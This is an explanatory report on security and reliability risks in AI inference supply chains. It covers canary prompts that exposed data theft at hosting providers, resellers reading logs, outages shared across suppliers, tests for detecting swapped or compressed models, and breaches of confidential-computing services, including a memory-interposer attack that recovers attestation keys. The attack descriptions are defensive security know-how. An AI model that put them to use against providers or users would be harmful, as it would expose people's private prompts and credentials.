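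Each prompt carried its own canaries, including web links, hostnames and keys to accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded everything anyone did in them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could match each use of a canary to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

A single canary identifies the request that leaked but may not show which company leaked it. Suppose a researcher puts a different canary in each prompt and sends some prompts through one router to providers X and Y, and others directly to X. If thieves use canaries from both routes to X but none from the route to Y, the leak is probably at X or somewhere downstream of it. If they use only canaries that went through the router to X, the leak could be in the connection between the router and X.

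Secrets that nobody uses are weaker evidence. If thieves copy a share $q$ of the requests at a company and try each copied secret with probability $r$, the chance that all of $n$ canaries stay silent is

$$(1-qr)^n.$$

If the thieves copy 2 percent of requests and try one secret in ten, there is about a 14 percent chance that they will try none of 1,000 canaries. This assumes the thefts are spread evenly. A thief who copies requests for only a few hours is easier to miss.

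Dragos also needed to identify the companies on each route. Moore describes the method as "something like traceroute for AI inference", after a standard tool that lists the machines an internet message passes through. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time. The team also sent slightly malformed requests. When a company rejects one, the router in front of it often puts the error message inside its own, so the final message shows several steps of the route.

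Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. A deployer on one of those routes would have had trouble listing its subprocessors correctly, even after reading every contract.

### Thefts at three providers

Attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest theft, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys.

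Some of those keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that a retention setting might not have protected these requests, because they may have been stolen before the provider applied it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had asked for zero data retention, but Moore wrote that such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

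The attackers tried some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and create their own users so they could come back. Altogether, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets that Dragos had sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

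This is strong evidence of theft, because an automatic safety check might open a link but would have no reason to add users to somebody else's account. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled those alongside the planted ones. That inference is reasonable, but the canaries don't show how many customers had data stolen.

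### Resellers who read their own logs

Some sellers on one marketplace for AI models read users' prompts without breaking into anything. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, so these sellers offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and read the logs.

They seem to have been individuals on home internet connections. One person in France tried to log in to Dragos's test servers as the administrator, typing in the passwords from two prompts by hand. Cornelißen (2026) says in *Dragos* that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys, so the seller may not have a legitimate account with the company that runs the model.

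A customer's requests could reach this marketplace without the customer choosing it. Dragos found a separate router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosure. A deployer could have checked that router's terms carefully and still sent the worker's question to a stranger's home computer. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

### Links that a Chinese lab opened

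Prompts also reached companies that customers had not chosen. Between July and October, systems at a Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. They opened the links in about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings gave no visible protection. The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

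Dragos's post did not name the lab, but it was very probably MiniMax. On November 26, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in which Dragos said MiniMax had exposed data from customers who had opted out of storage.

MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier. As *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises it, a security monitoring system extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened links.

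The explanation is plausible, because security software often opens links to check for malware. It also confirms that MiniMax kept part of what customers had asked providers not to keep. Earlier, 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, had reported that someone or something opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, so the links must have been stored in the meantime. If the worker had pasted a private link to a doctor's letter, a system like this could have opened the letter days later.

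In one incident, somebody posted the secret link from a Dragos prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in storage. KBY Technologies takes this as evidence that the full prompt was stored, but the person could have found the link in a security log containing only links. An engineer investigating Dragos's complaint might well have searched such a log and shared the result with colleagues.

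Dragos also recorded large American providers returning to links after a request. Cornelißen reports that one provider opened a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to fetch web pages, but that doesn't explain why it would keep a customer's private link for two months.

### The limits of the Dragos study

The canaries prove that secrets leaked from the requests that contained them, but they don't measure the share of providers that leak. Dragos chose which services to test and has not named the three hosting companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it found three leaks among ten providers or a hundred. Two million prompts is a large sample of requests, but it may cover fairly few companies.

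The bait also determined which thieves Dragos could catch. An AWS key attracts people who want computing power or access to other systems. Someone who collects legal or medical conversations might never use the key, and neither would a company that copies prompts to train a model. The study could therefore have missed the kind of theft that would hurt the warehouse worker most.

Dragos sells security products and benefits when companies worry about their suppliers, which is a reason to be careful with its interpretations. But several companies have confirmed parts of the story against their own interest. MiniMax admitted opening links, and Together AI disclosed the theft of its stored samples. Phala, another provider, reported that an attacker had taken over one of its servers. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether these companies are among the three breached providers.

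### How OpenRouter and Novita responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that the company had removed three providers, without naming them. The 125 endpoints that lost their zero-retention status included some that the researchers had flagged and others that OpenRouter removed as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected and emphasised that Dragos had found no breach of its own systems.

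OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's tests to run continuously. It is also checking network routes to find providers that forward requests to third parties, and providers must pass validation before their endpoints can return to the list. These checks improve on accepting a provider's stated policy. But the three providers OpenRouter removed may have other customers, who can't easily find out about the removal.

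Novita, a provider that offers MiniMax's models, blamed a routing error. According to Cornelißen's summary, some requests wrongly went on to MiniMax's own service, and third parties may have read or stored them. Novita gave no dates, so its customers can't tell which of their prompts were affected. A deployer might choose an American host for a Chinese lab's model to keep prompts away from the lab. An error like this one would send prompts to the lab anyway, and the deployer would see no difference.

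Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of the models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts to those models as exposed and to revoke any keys or passwords they found there.

### Leaks through other suppliers

Some suppliers hold customers' data without handling a prompt. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their accounts. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25, and OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

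According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include chats, requests to the models, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first described those affected as API users, then added in December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted support tickets or logged in to the developer site.

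The stolen details are most useful for *phishing*, in which a criminal pretends to be a trusted company to get a password. A phishing email is more convincing if it correctly names the recipient's OpenAI organisation. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other vendors. No setting for prompts would have protected this data, because it didn't come from prompts.

Open-source software creates a different risk because it runs inside a company's own systems. LiteLLM, a package that lets developers call many providers' models through one interface, can do much of a router's work on the deployer's server. Attackers compromised it in March 2026. A compromised package of this kind can expose the deployer's provider keys and any prompts that pass through it. It gives attackers no direct access to the providers' logs, although a stolen key might let them read files that the deployer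 has stored with a provider.

Attackers have used the same approach on other developer tools. *How TeamPCP Turned Developer Tools Into a Route for Data Theft* (Harpur, 2026) describes a group that compromised security scanners, software packages and a developer extension to steal credentials and data from the machines that ran them. A data-processing agreement offers little protection against these attacks, because the deployer usually has no contract with a package's authors, who may be victims themselves.

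In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral reported getting into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached conversations, source code or model weights.

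Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both companies accept that the intrusion happened. As with Mixpanel, the exposed customer data concerned accounts and contacts, which companies often store separately from the systems that run models.

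### Why a privacy setting may stop at the first company

A privacy setting is an instruction to the company that receives it. When the deployer asks the router for zero data retention, the router picks a provider from its list and sends a new request under its own account. If the provider passes the work to another company, it sends another request. That company may not offer zero data retention, or may offer it only to customers with a special agreement. Zero data retention applies throughout only if each company passes the instruction on and the next one enforces it.

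The chance of this falls as the chain gets longer. If company $i$ enforces the setting with probability $p_i$, and their failures are independent, the chance that all $m$ companies do is

$$p_1p_2\cdots p_m.$$

If four companies are each 95 percent reliable, the chance that none of them fails is about 81 percent. A hidden reseller can bring that chance close to zero, because nobody has asked the reseller for anything.

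The names of the settings also mislead people. OpenRouter's customers can turn off training in their accounts, which excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. To exclude providers that store prompts, a developer has to change the data-collection setting from its default, "allow", to "deny". A deployer that turned off only training might reasonably but wrongly think it had told everyone to delete the worker's question.

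The law doesn't always protect users' records either. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid providers of generative AI from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or unlawfully giving users' records to others. But the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a foreign deployer whose prompts reach a Chinese lab through two American companies probably can't rely on them.

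### Fixed lists, direct contracts and continuous tests

A deployer can give the router a short list of approved providers instead of accepting its whole pool. Dragos recommends this, along with avoiding reseller marketplaces and checking that the privacy settings change where requests go. A short list gives the deployer fewer companies to check and probably removes the worst sellers, but it also leaves fewer alternatives when a provider fails. It would not have stopped Novita's error, because the deployer would have approved Novita, and Novita would still have passed the request on.

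Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the router and any resellers, and Dragos considers this the smallest exposure short of running a model yourself. It also gives the deployer a direct contract under which it can sue the provider. The provider can still suffer a breach or share data with its own suppliers, and a small deployer may have to accept standard terms that let the provider keep prompts for 30 days. A direct contract is still the best choice for the legal assistant if one provider's models are good enough, because the assistant needs legal accuracy more than a choice of fifty models.

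Canary tests check what companies do instead of what they promise, but they have to run often. Suppose a thief copies every request for two hours on each of three days. A deployer that sends one canary a day, at a random time, has only a

$$1-\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^3\approx 23\%$$

chance of having one stolen. A canary every hour would put at least one in each period, and the deployer would find out as soon as the thief tried it. The tests must also resemble ordinary traffic, or a dishonest provider could learn to recognise them and treat them better than everything else.

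Canaries don't prevent theft, so deployers also need to send less data. Software can strip keys, passwords and private links from most prompts without making the answers worse, and an owner can replace a leaked key in minutes. But the assistant needs the facts of the worker's illness and dismissal to answer her, and she can't replace those if they leak.

For the most sensitive cases, the deployer could run an open model on its own machine. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Dragos thinks most teams should run their own model only for such cases. The legal assistant's deployer could handle questions about health and union membership on its own machine and send the rest to a provider, but its software would have to sort the questions correctly before sending any.

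## Outages and changes that come from suppliers

The legal assistant's suppliers can affect the worker without reading her question. When a supplier has an outage, the assistant stops answering, and when one changes a model, the assistant may give different advice. She sees only the assistant, so she will probably blame the deployer for both.

### Availability and shared failures

Suppose the assistant needs five suppliers to answer a question: the deployer's cloud host, the company that filters its traffic, the router, the provider, and the provider's own cloud host. Each works 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures are independent. The share of the time that all five work is

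$$0.999^5\approx 0.995.$$

One such supplier is down for about 9 hours a year, while the assistant is down for about 44.

A backup provider helps a lot if it fails at different times from the first. Two independent providers that are each down 0.1 percent of the time are both down for only a millionth of the time. But if they rent machines from the same cloud company, a failure there can stop both. Let $q$ be the share of time that each provider is down, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of that downtime that comes from shared causes. Both are down for about

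$$\beta q+(1-\beta)^2q^2$$

of the time. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime from shared causes ($\beta$) | Time per year with both providers down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 seconds |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 8.8 hours |

Even if two providers on the same cloud share only a tenth of their downtime, both are down at once for about 100 times as long as they would be if their outages were independent. Adding a third provider on that cloud would hardly help, because it can't reduce the shared downtime.

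### Faults that look like the customer's mistake

OpenRouter sells protection against any one provider's outages, but every request to those providers then depends on OpenRouter. OpenRouter (2026) traced two of its outages, on February 17 and 19, to a cache it uses to check customers' keys quickly, which an outside company runs. Each time, the cache dropped its connections to OpenRouter's database. In the first outage, about a fifth of requests initially failed with error code 500, which indicates a server error.

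The cache then recovered, but all its entries were invalid, so every request needed a database lookup, and the database couldn't keep up. When a lookup timed out, OpenRouter returned code 401 and the message "User not found". On February 17, between 80 and 90 percent of requests failed for 25 minutes, and some customers spent time looking for faults in their own keys.

A wrong error code can also stop a backup from working. A deployer might reasonably program its software to switch suppliers after a server failure but alert an engineer after a 401, since a person normally has to fix a rejected key. OpenRouter now returns 503, "service unavailable", in this situation.

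OpenRouter's two outages lasted 38 and 35 minutes. Engineers blamed the first on a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, because one happened at the same time. That diagnosis contributed to the second outage. OpenRouter has since limited how fast requests can reach the database when the cache is empty. It also accepted responsibility for staying online when a supplier fails. That seems right, because its customers have no contract with the cache company, which OpenRouter still hasn't named.

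Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a platform fault in March that disrupted GPT-5.2 in seven regions for about 20 hours. Customers received error codes 400 and 429, which normally mean that the customer sent a malformed request or too many requests.

### Three large outages

In October 2025, a system that AWS had built for resilience caused a long outage. Many AWS services rely on a database called DynamoDB, which programs find through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into network addresses. AWS ran three independent copies of the software that updates those addresses, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy fell behind and replaced the current list of addresses with a much older one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that was now in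 use, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but backlogs in other systems stretched the disruption to more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services with problems. Perplexity, an AI search company, also blamed AWS for an outage that day. Choosing a different region didn't fully protect customers. AWS found that for about an hour and a half, users of its Redshift database couldn't run queries with one common kind of login in any region, because the software checked those logins in Virginia.

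A Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025 lasted about five and a half hours. It disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and OpenAI's video app, Sora, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare sits between users and the websites they visit, so a model can be running normally while nobody can reach it. OpenRouter also uses Cloudflare, so a deployer that relies on OpenRouter to switch between OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on Cloudflare to reach the router and both providers.

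Microsoft's global outage in mid-November was probably the most important comparable event of 2026. It disrupted businesses and government agencies (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists it first and includes OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations it hit. Many deployers would choose one of these two companies as a backup for the other, but a single cloud company's failure affected both. Haranas attributes the year's major outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than attacks.

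### Dependencies that outages reveal

AI providers rarely publish a full list of the suppliers they need to stay online, but outsiders can sometimes identify one from the timing of failures. On July 23, 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's developer interface had problems for almost seven hours. OpenAI said the problems began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time and blamed an unnamed infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system had removed network routes from more equipment than intended. A news report, Petri's *Microsoft*, gives the same start time and cause for an outage in Microsoft's West US cloud region, so the unnamed provider was almost certainly Microsoft.

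The evidence is weaker for September 3, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the problems with Claude and Grok began within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI's began at 10:43. Ticong calculated that all three were disrupted together for 93 minutes. That may be too high, because *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI applied a fix after about 34 minutes and later had a second period of errors.

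SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its Memphis computing centre had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic attributed Claude's outage only to an infrastructure issue. But Constantin (2026) had reported in June, in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a SpaceX data centre, and Colossus 1 is in Memphis.

A coincidence in timing is fairly weak evidence by itself. If two unrelated providers each have 50 outages a year at random times, the chance that a particular outage at one starts within five minutes of an outage at the other is

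$$\frac{50\times 10}{525{,}600}\approx 0.1\%,$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. Over a whole year, the chance of at least one such coincidence is about 5 percent, and it is higher for anyone who watches many pairs of companies. The rental agreement makes a shared cause much more likely for Claude and Grok, although Anthropic may have been using the data centre for training rather than for customers' requests. OpenAI blamed a routing error that started more than an hour later, so there is little reason to connect its outage to Memphis.

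The timing of a provider's outages reveals its suppliers, which makes it a covert channel in Lampson's terms. A deployer can use this channel by recording when each of its providers fails. Two providers that repeatedly fail together are poor backups for each other, even if their documentation implies that they are independent.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A provider can change a model without interrupting the service or renaming the model. It might substitute a different model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing by passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's. It might compress the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory the weights need by three quarters but introduces rounding errors. Or it might retrain the model, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

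*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, introduced a way to check for such changes using only the text of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because a model that picks words at random often gives different answers to the same prompt.

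The test therefore compares how much answers agree within each set and between the two sets. Let $k(a,b)$ be the number of positions at which texts $a$ and $b$ have the same character. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the trusted copy and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the service, the *maximum mean discrepancy* for a prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb E[k(y,y')]+\mathbb E[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(y,z)].$$

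Suppose the only possible answers are "Y" and "N". The trusted model outputs "Y" 80 percent of the time, and the service outputs it 60 percent of the time. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, two from the service match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.56. The discrepancy is $0.68+0.52-2\times0.56=0.08$. It would be zero if the two models were identical.

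The figure varies slightly from sample to sample, so the tester needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce. A standard method is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. If only 1 percent of the random splits give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the models probably differ.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent on models the researchers had deliberately altered, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's released weights. The test can't distinguish between a company compressing the model to save money, making a software mistake or using a different setting, so the result doesn't mean that eleven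 companies were cheating. The result is also more than two years old, which makes it weak evidence about those companies today.

Two methods from 2025 need fewer answers from the service or get more information from each. The first, by Zhu and colleagues and described in *DiFR* (2025), takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy scores each answer by how highly it ranks the answer's words. If the models match, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores. Sending each prompt only once also makes the test harder for a dishonest provider to spot.

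*DiFR* goes further by having the service and the local copy use the same random seed, the number that determines their random choices. The two should then produce almost identical text, and the method could reliably detect 4-bit compression within 300 tokens. The provider has to reveal how it makes its random choices, so this works better as a contract term than as an unannounced check.

### What a deployer can detect, and the cost

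With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, a deployer would need 250 requests. At 50 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about 13 cents.

A provider that substitutes another model for only some requests is much harder to catch. If it substitutes the model for a share $r$ of requests, the discrepancy shrinks to $r^2$ times its full size, and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/r^2$. At $r=0.1$, detection takes 25,000 requests instead of 250. The answers would cost only about $13, but a provider could easily notice 1,000 copies of the same question.

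The deployer's bigger problem is that it has no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. It can save the assistant's answers on launch day and compare later ones with them. This can detect a change made after launch but can't show that the provider was serving the right model at launch. Frequent testing also raises false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so a rate of 0.1 percent would be more sensible.

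A detected change may be harmless. The deployer mainly cares whether the advice has got worse, which takes more work to find out. Suppose the assistant used to answer 90 percent of legal questions correctly and now answers 85 percent correctly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the deployer needs about 700 questions with known answers for each version. The simpler test for any change is still useful for deciding when to run this larger one.

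### Version pinning and incident notices

*Pinning* means requesting a fixed, usually dated, version of a model instead of a name that points to the latest one. It is worth doing for the legal assistant because it lets the deployer test a new version before the worker relies on it. Pinning works only until the provider retires the old version, as developers who depended on GPT-4o found. A pinned model also keeps its known faults, and the provider may still change the software that runs it. When several providers offer the same open model, a deployer that uses a router needs to pin the provider as well, since providers may compress the model differently.

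Incident notices help deployers tell a supplier's fault from their own, but they often arrive late and leave out the supplier's name. According to btw.media, OpenAI opened its public incident on July 23 at 15:36 UTC, 52 minutes after the start time it later gave. Barua found in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* that some companies acknowledged the problem within minutes while others took much longer. Barua's company, IncidentHub, sells outage monitoring and so has an interest in this finding, but a deployer can check how late notices are by sending each provider a short test request every minute.

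IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026) records that in August, Anthropic blamed an "upstream cloud provider" for about three hours of errors in its coding tool. A deployer needs to know the supplier's name to choose a backup that doesn't rely on the same supplier, so it should ask for the names of critical suppliers before signing a contract. The provider may have contractual or security reasons for withholding them, so a confidentiality agreement may be necessary. The deployer should also have a second way to reach those suppliers. During the AWS outage, customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours because a system that checked their accounts wrongly rejected them.

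### Backup providers and the data they receive

A backup model has to work without preparation on the day it is needed. Ticong suggests testing it by temporarily removing the main model and checking that staff can finish the same task without new permissions or rewritten prompts. The legal assistant's deployer should also check the backup's advice, because instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another. If the backup often gets time limits wrong, an error message would be safer for the worker than an answer.

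Every backup also adds a provider, and usually that provider's cloud host and other suppliers, to the companies that can receive the worker's words. How much they receive depends on how the deployer uses the backup. If an assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and the main provider is down 0.1 percent of the time, a backup used only during those outages receives about 365 requests a year. If the router instead splits traffic evenly between the two providers, the backup receives more than 180,000.

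Even a single request can reveal a lot, because each prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation. Switching providers in the middle of the worker's dispute could send the backup provider weeks of messages about her illness and her employer. The deployer therefore needs a separate zero-retention agreement with the backup provider before any switch. It can use invented cases when it regularly tests the backup.

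For questions about health or union membership, the deployer could turn off automatic switching between providers and ask the worker whether to wait or send the question to another one. The deployer can't know which the worker would prefer without asking. Most people with a legal question can wait an hour, but someone with a deadline that evening may prefer to share her case with one more provider.

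## Hardware that keeps the operator from reading requests

Every company that decrypts the worker's prompt can read it, including any backup provider. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running software in hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data. This returns to Lampson's original aim of letting customers use a service without showing its owner what they typed.

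### How confidential computing works

The processor sets aside part of its memory for one virtual machine and uses a key that stays inside the chip to encrypt everything written there. The operator can start the virtual machine or shut it down, but an administrator who looks at its memory sees scrambled data. Engineers call the protected region a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Large models also need a graphics chip (GPU), and NVIDIA extended the protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other.

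Encryption is little use if the software inside the region copies prompts to the operator, so the hardware also records which software it loads. In a typical design, it computes a fingerprint of each component $c_i$ with a hash function $H$ and folds it into a running total:

$$R_i=H\big(R_{i-1}\,\Vert\,H(c_i)\big),$$

where $\Vert$ means joining two strings. Changing one character of any component changes the final value $R_n$, called the *measurement*.

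The chip then signs a statement, called an *attestation*, containing the measurement, a random number chosen by the client and a public key whose private half exists only inside the protected region. The client checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement is on a list of approved software. The client encrypts the prompt with the public key only if all three checks pass. A key server can run the same checks before it releases the keys that decrypt stored conversations or model weights.

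A valid attestation proves that a genuine chip's key signed a particular software fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the software is free of bugs or that anyone has read its source code. It also doesn't show where the machine is or whether somebody has taken over the software since it started.

The protection also depends on who checks the attestation. If the legal assistant's deployer builds the prompt on an ordinary server, the hardware can hide the worker's question from the provider but not from the deployer. A router that decrypts requests can also read the question. To hide it from all three, the worker's phone would have to check the attestation and encrypt the question directly to the protected machine. The software that looks up employment law would also have to run in protected hardware.

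### What outsiders can inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. In its 2024 security description, Apple commits to recording the measurement of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. An iPhone sends data only to machines whose measurements are in the log. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days, along with the source code of some security-critical parts and a version researchers can run on a Mac. The machines have no remote login for administrators, and a relay run by another company hides the user's IP address.

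Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and uses attestation between its machines. At launch, outsiders could inspect much less of it than of Apple's system. They relied mainly on Google's technical brief and an assessment by NCC Group, a security firm Google had hired. NCC Group concluded that the design limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. This helps protect users against a rogue employee, but they still have to trust Google.

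NEAR AI, an independent provider, runs open models on Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

| System | What outsiders can inspect | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Published software, a public log of measurements, some source code, a test version | Apple's chips, and its control of both the software and the machines |
| Google's Private AI Compute at launch | A technical brief and NCC Group's findings | Google's proprietary hardware and most of its software |
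| NEAR AI's confidential service | Source code, dependencies, deployment settings and attestations | Intel's and NVIDIA's chips, and the security of the data centre |

Publishing code helps only if skilled people read it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversalflaw, a type of bug that lets an input reach files outside its intended folder, in Apple's system. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000. Independent providers attract less scrutiny. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) found only one professional audit of software that several of them use, and knew of no bug bounty that covered it.

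Miller also describes a flaw in the service run by Venice, a company that resells protected models. Venice's customers encrypt their prompts, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. Someone who controlled the server could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

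### Phala and NEAR AI in November 2026

Phala sells only this kind of protected service, yet an attacker took over one of its servers. According to Cornelißen, the server was running in production without its full hardening, and the attacker could read requests as the server processed them. By Phala's account, the affected requests were all those for one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, that arrived through OpenRouter between October 21 and the morning of November 8.

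Miller explains that the attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. The server was in a developer bypass mode, a test setting that switches off normal checks. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

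Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) listing advertises signed receipts and attestation reports for the model, and advises customers to use a client that verifies them. But for these requests, Phala's direct customer was OpenRouter. A deployer using OpenRouter had no direct connection to Phala that it could refuse, and the worker would not have known that Phala was involved.

Phala lost most of its traffic because of the incident. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after November 11. According to Miller, Phala was apparently one of the three unnamed providers that OpenRouter removed.

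NEAR AI had a different failure in the same week, when an attacker exploited a bug in SGLang, the serving program that ran inside its protected machines. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on November 8 the attacker could have watched requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the protected hardware.

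The bug was in a part of SGLang that loads new model weights, and an attacker could use it to run code. An administrator's password normally protects this part, but according to Miller, NEAR AI had never set one, and a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests through. Volunteers at teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had recorded in August that the password was missing. They didn't notice that this part of SGLang could run code or that the proxy had a bug.

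An attestation check would probably not have protected customers here. NEAR AI was running the software it said it was running, and the attacker took control of it only after it started, so its measurement at launch could still have been correct. NEAR AI has fixed the bug on all its servers and now examines the serving software as strictly as the protected hardware.

### Attacks on the memory itself

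An operator who owns the machine can also attack the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts. The attack also required control of the machine's operating system, which an operator already has.

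The attack works because Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically. The same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an attacker who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of encrypted values.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. To make a signature, the chip picks a secret one-time number $k$ and processes it a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to look up an entry in a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and watching 64 look-ups reveals all 256 bits of $k$. In the standard signature scheme, the public values $r$ and $s$, the hash $z$ of the signed message and the private key $d$ satisfy

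$$s=k^{-1}(z+rd)\pmod n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=r^{-1}(sk-z)\pmod n,$$

where $n$ is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can therefore calculate the private key.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any software on any machine. They ran a language-model application that used dstack, Phala's software for running programs in protected machines. The application ran without protection but still passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's confidential-computing checks. For NVIDIA's check, the researchers presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer.

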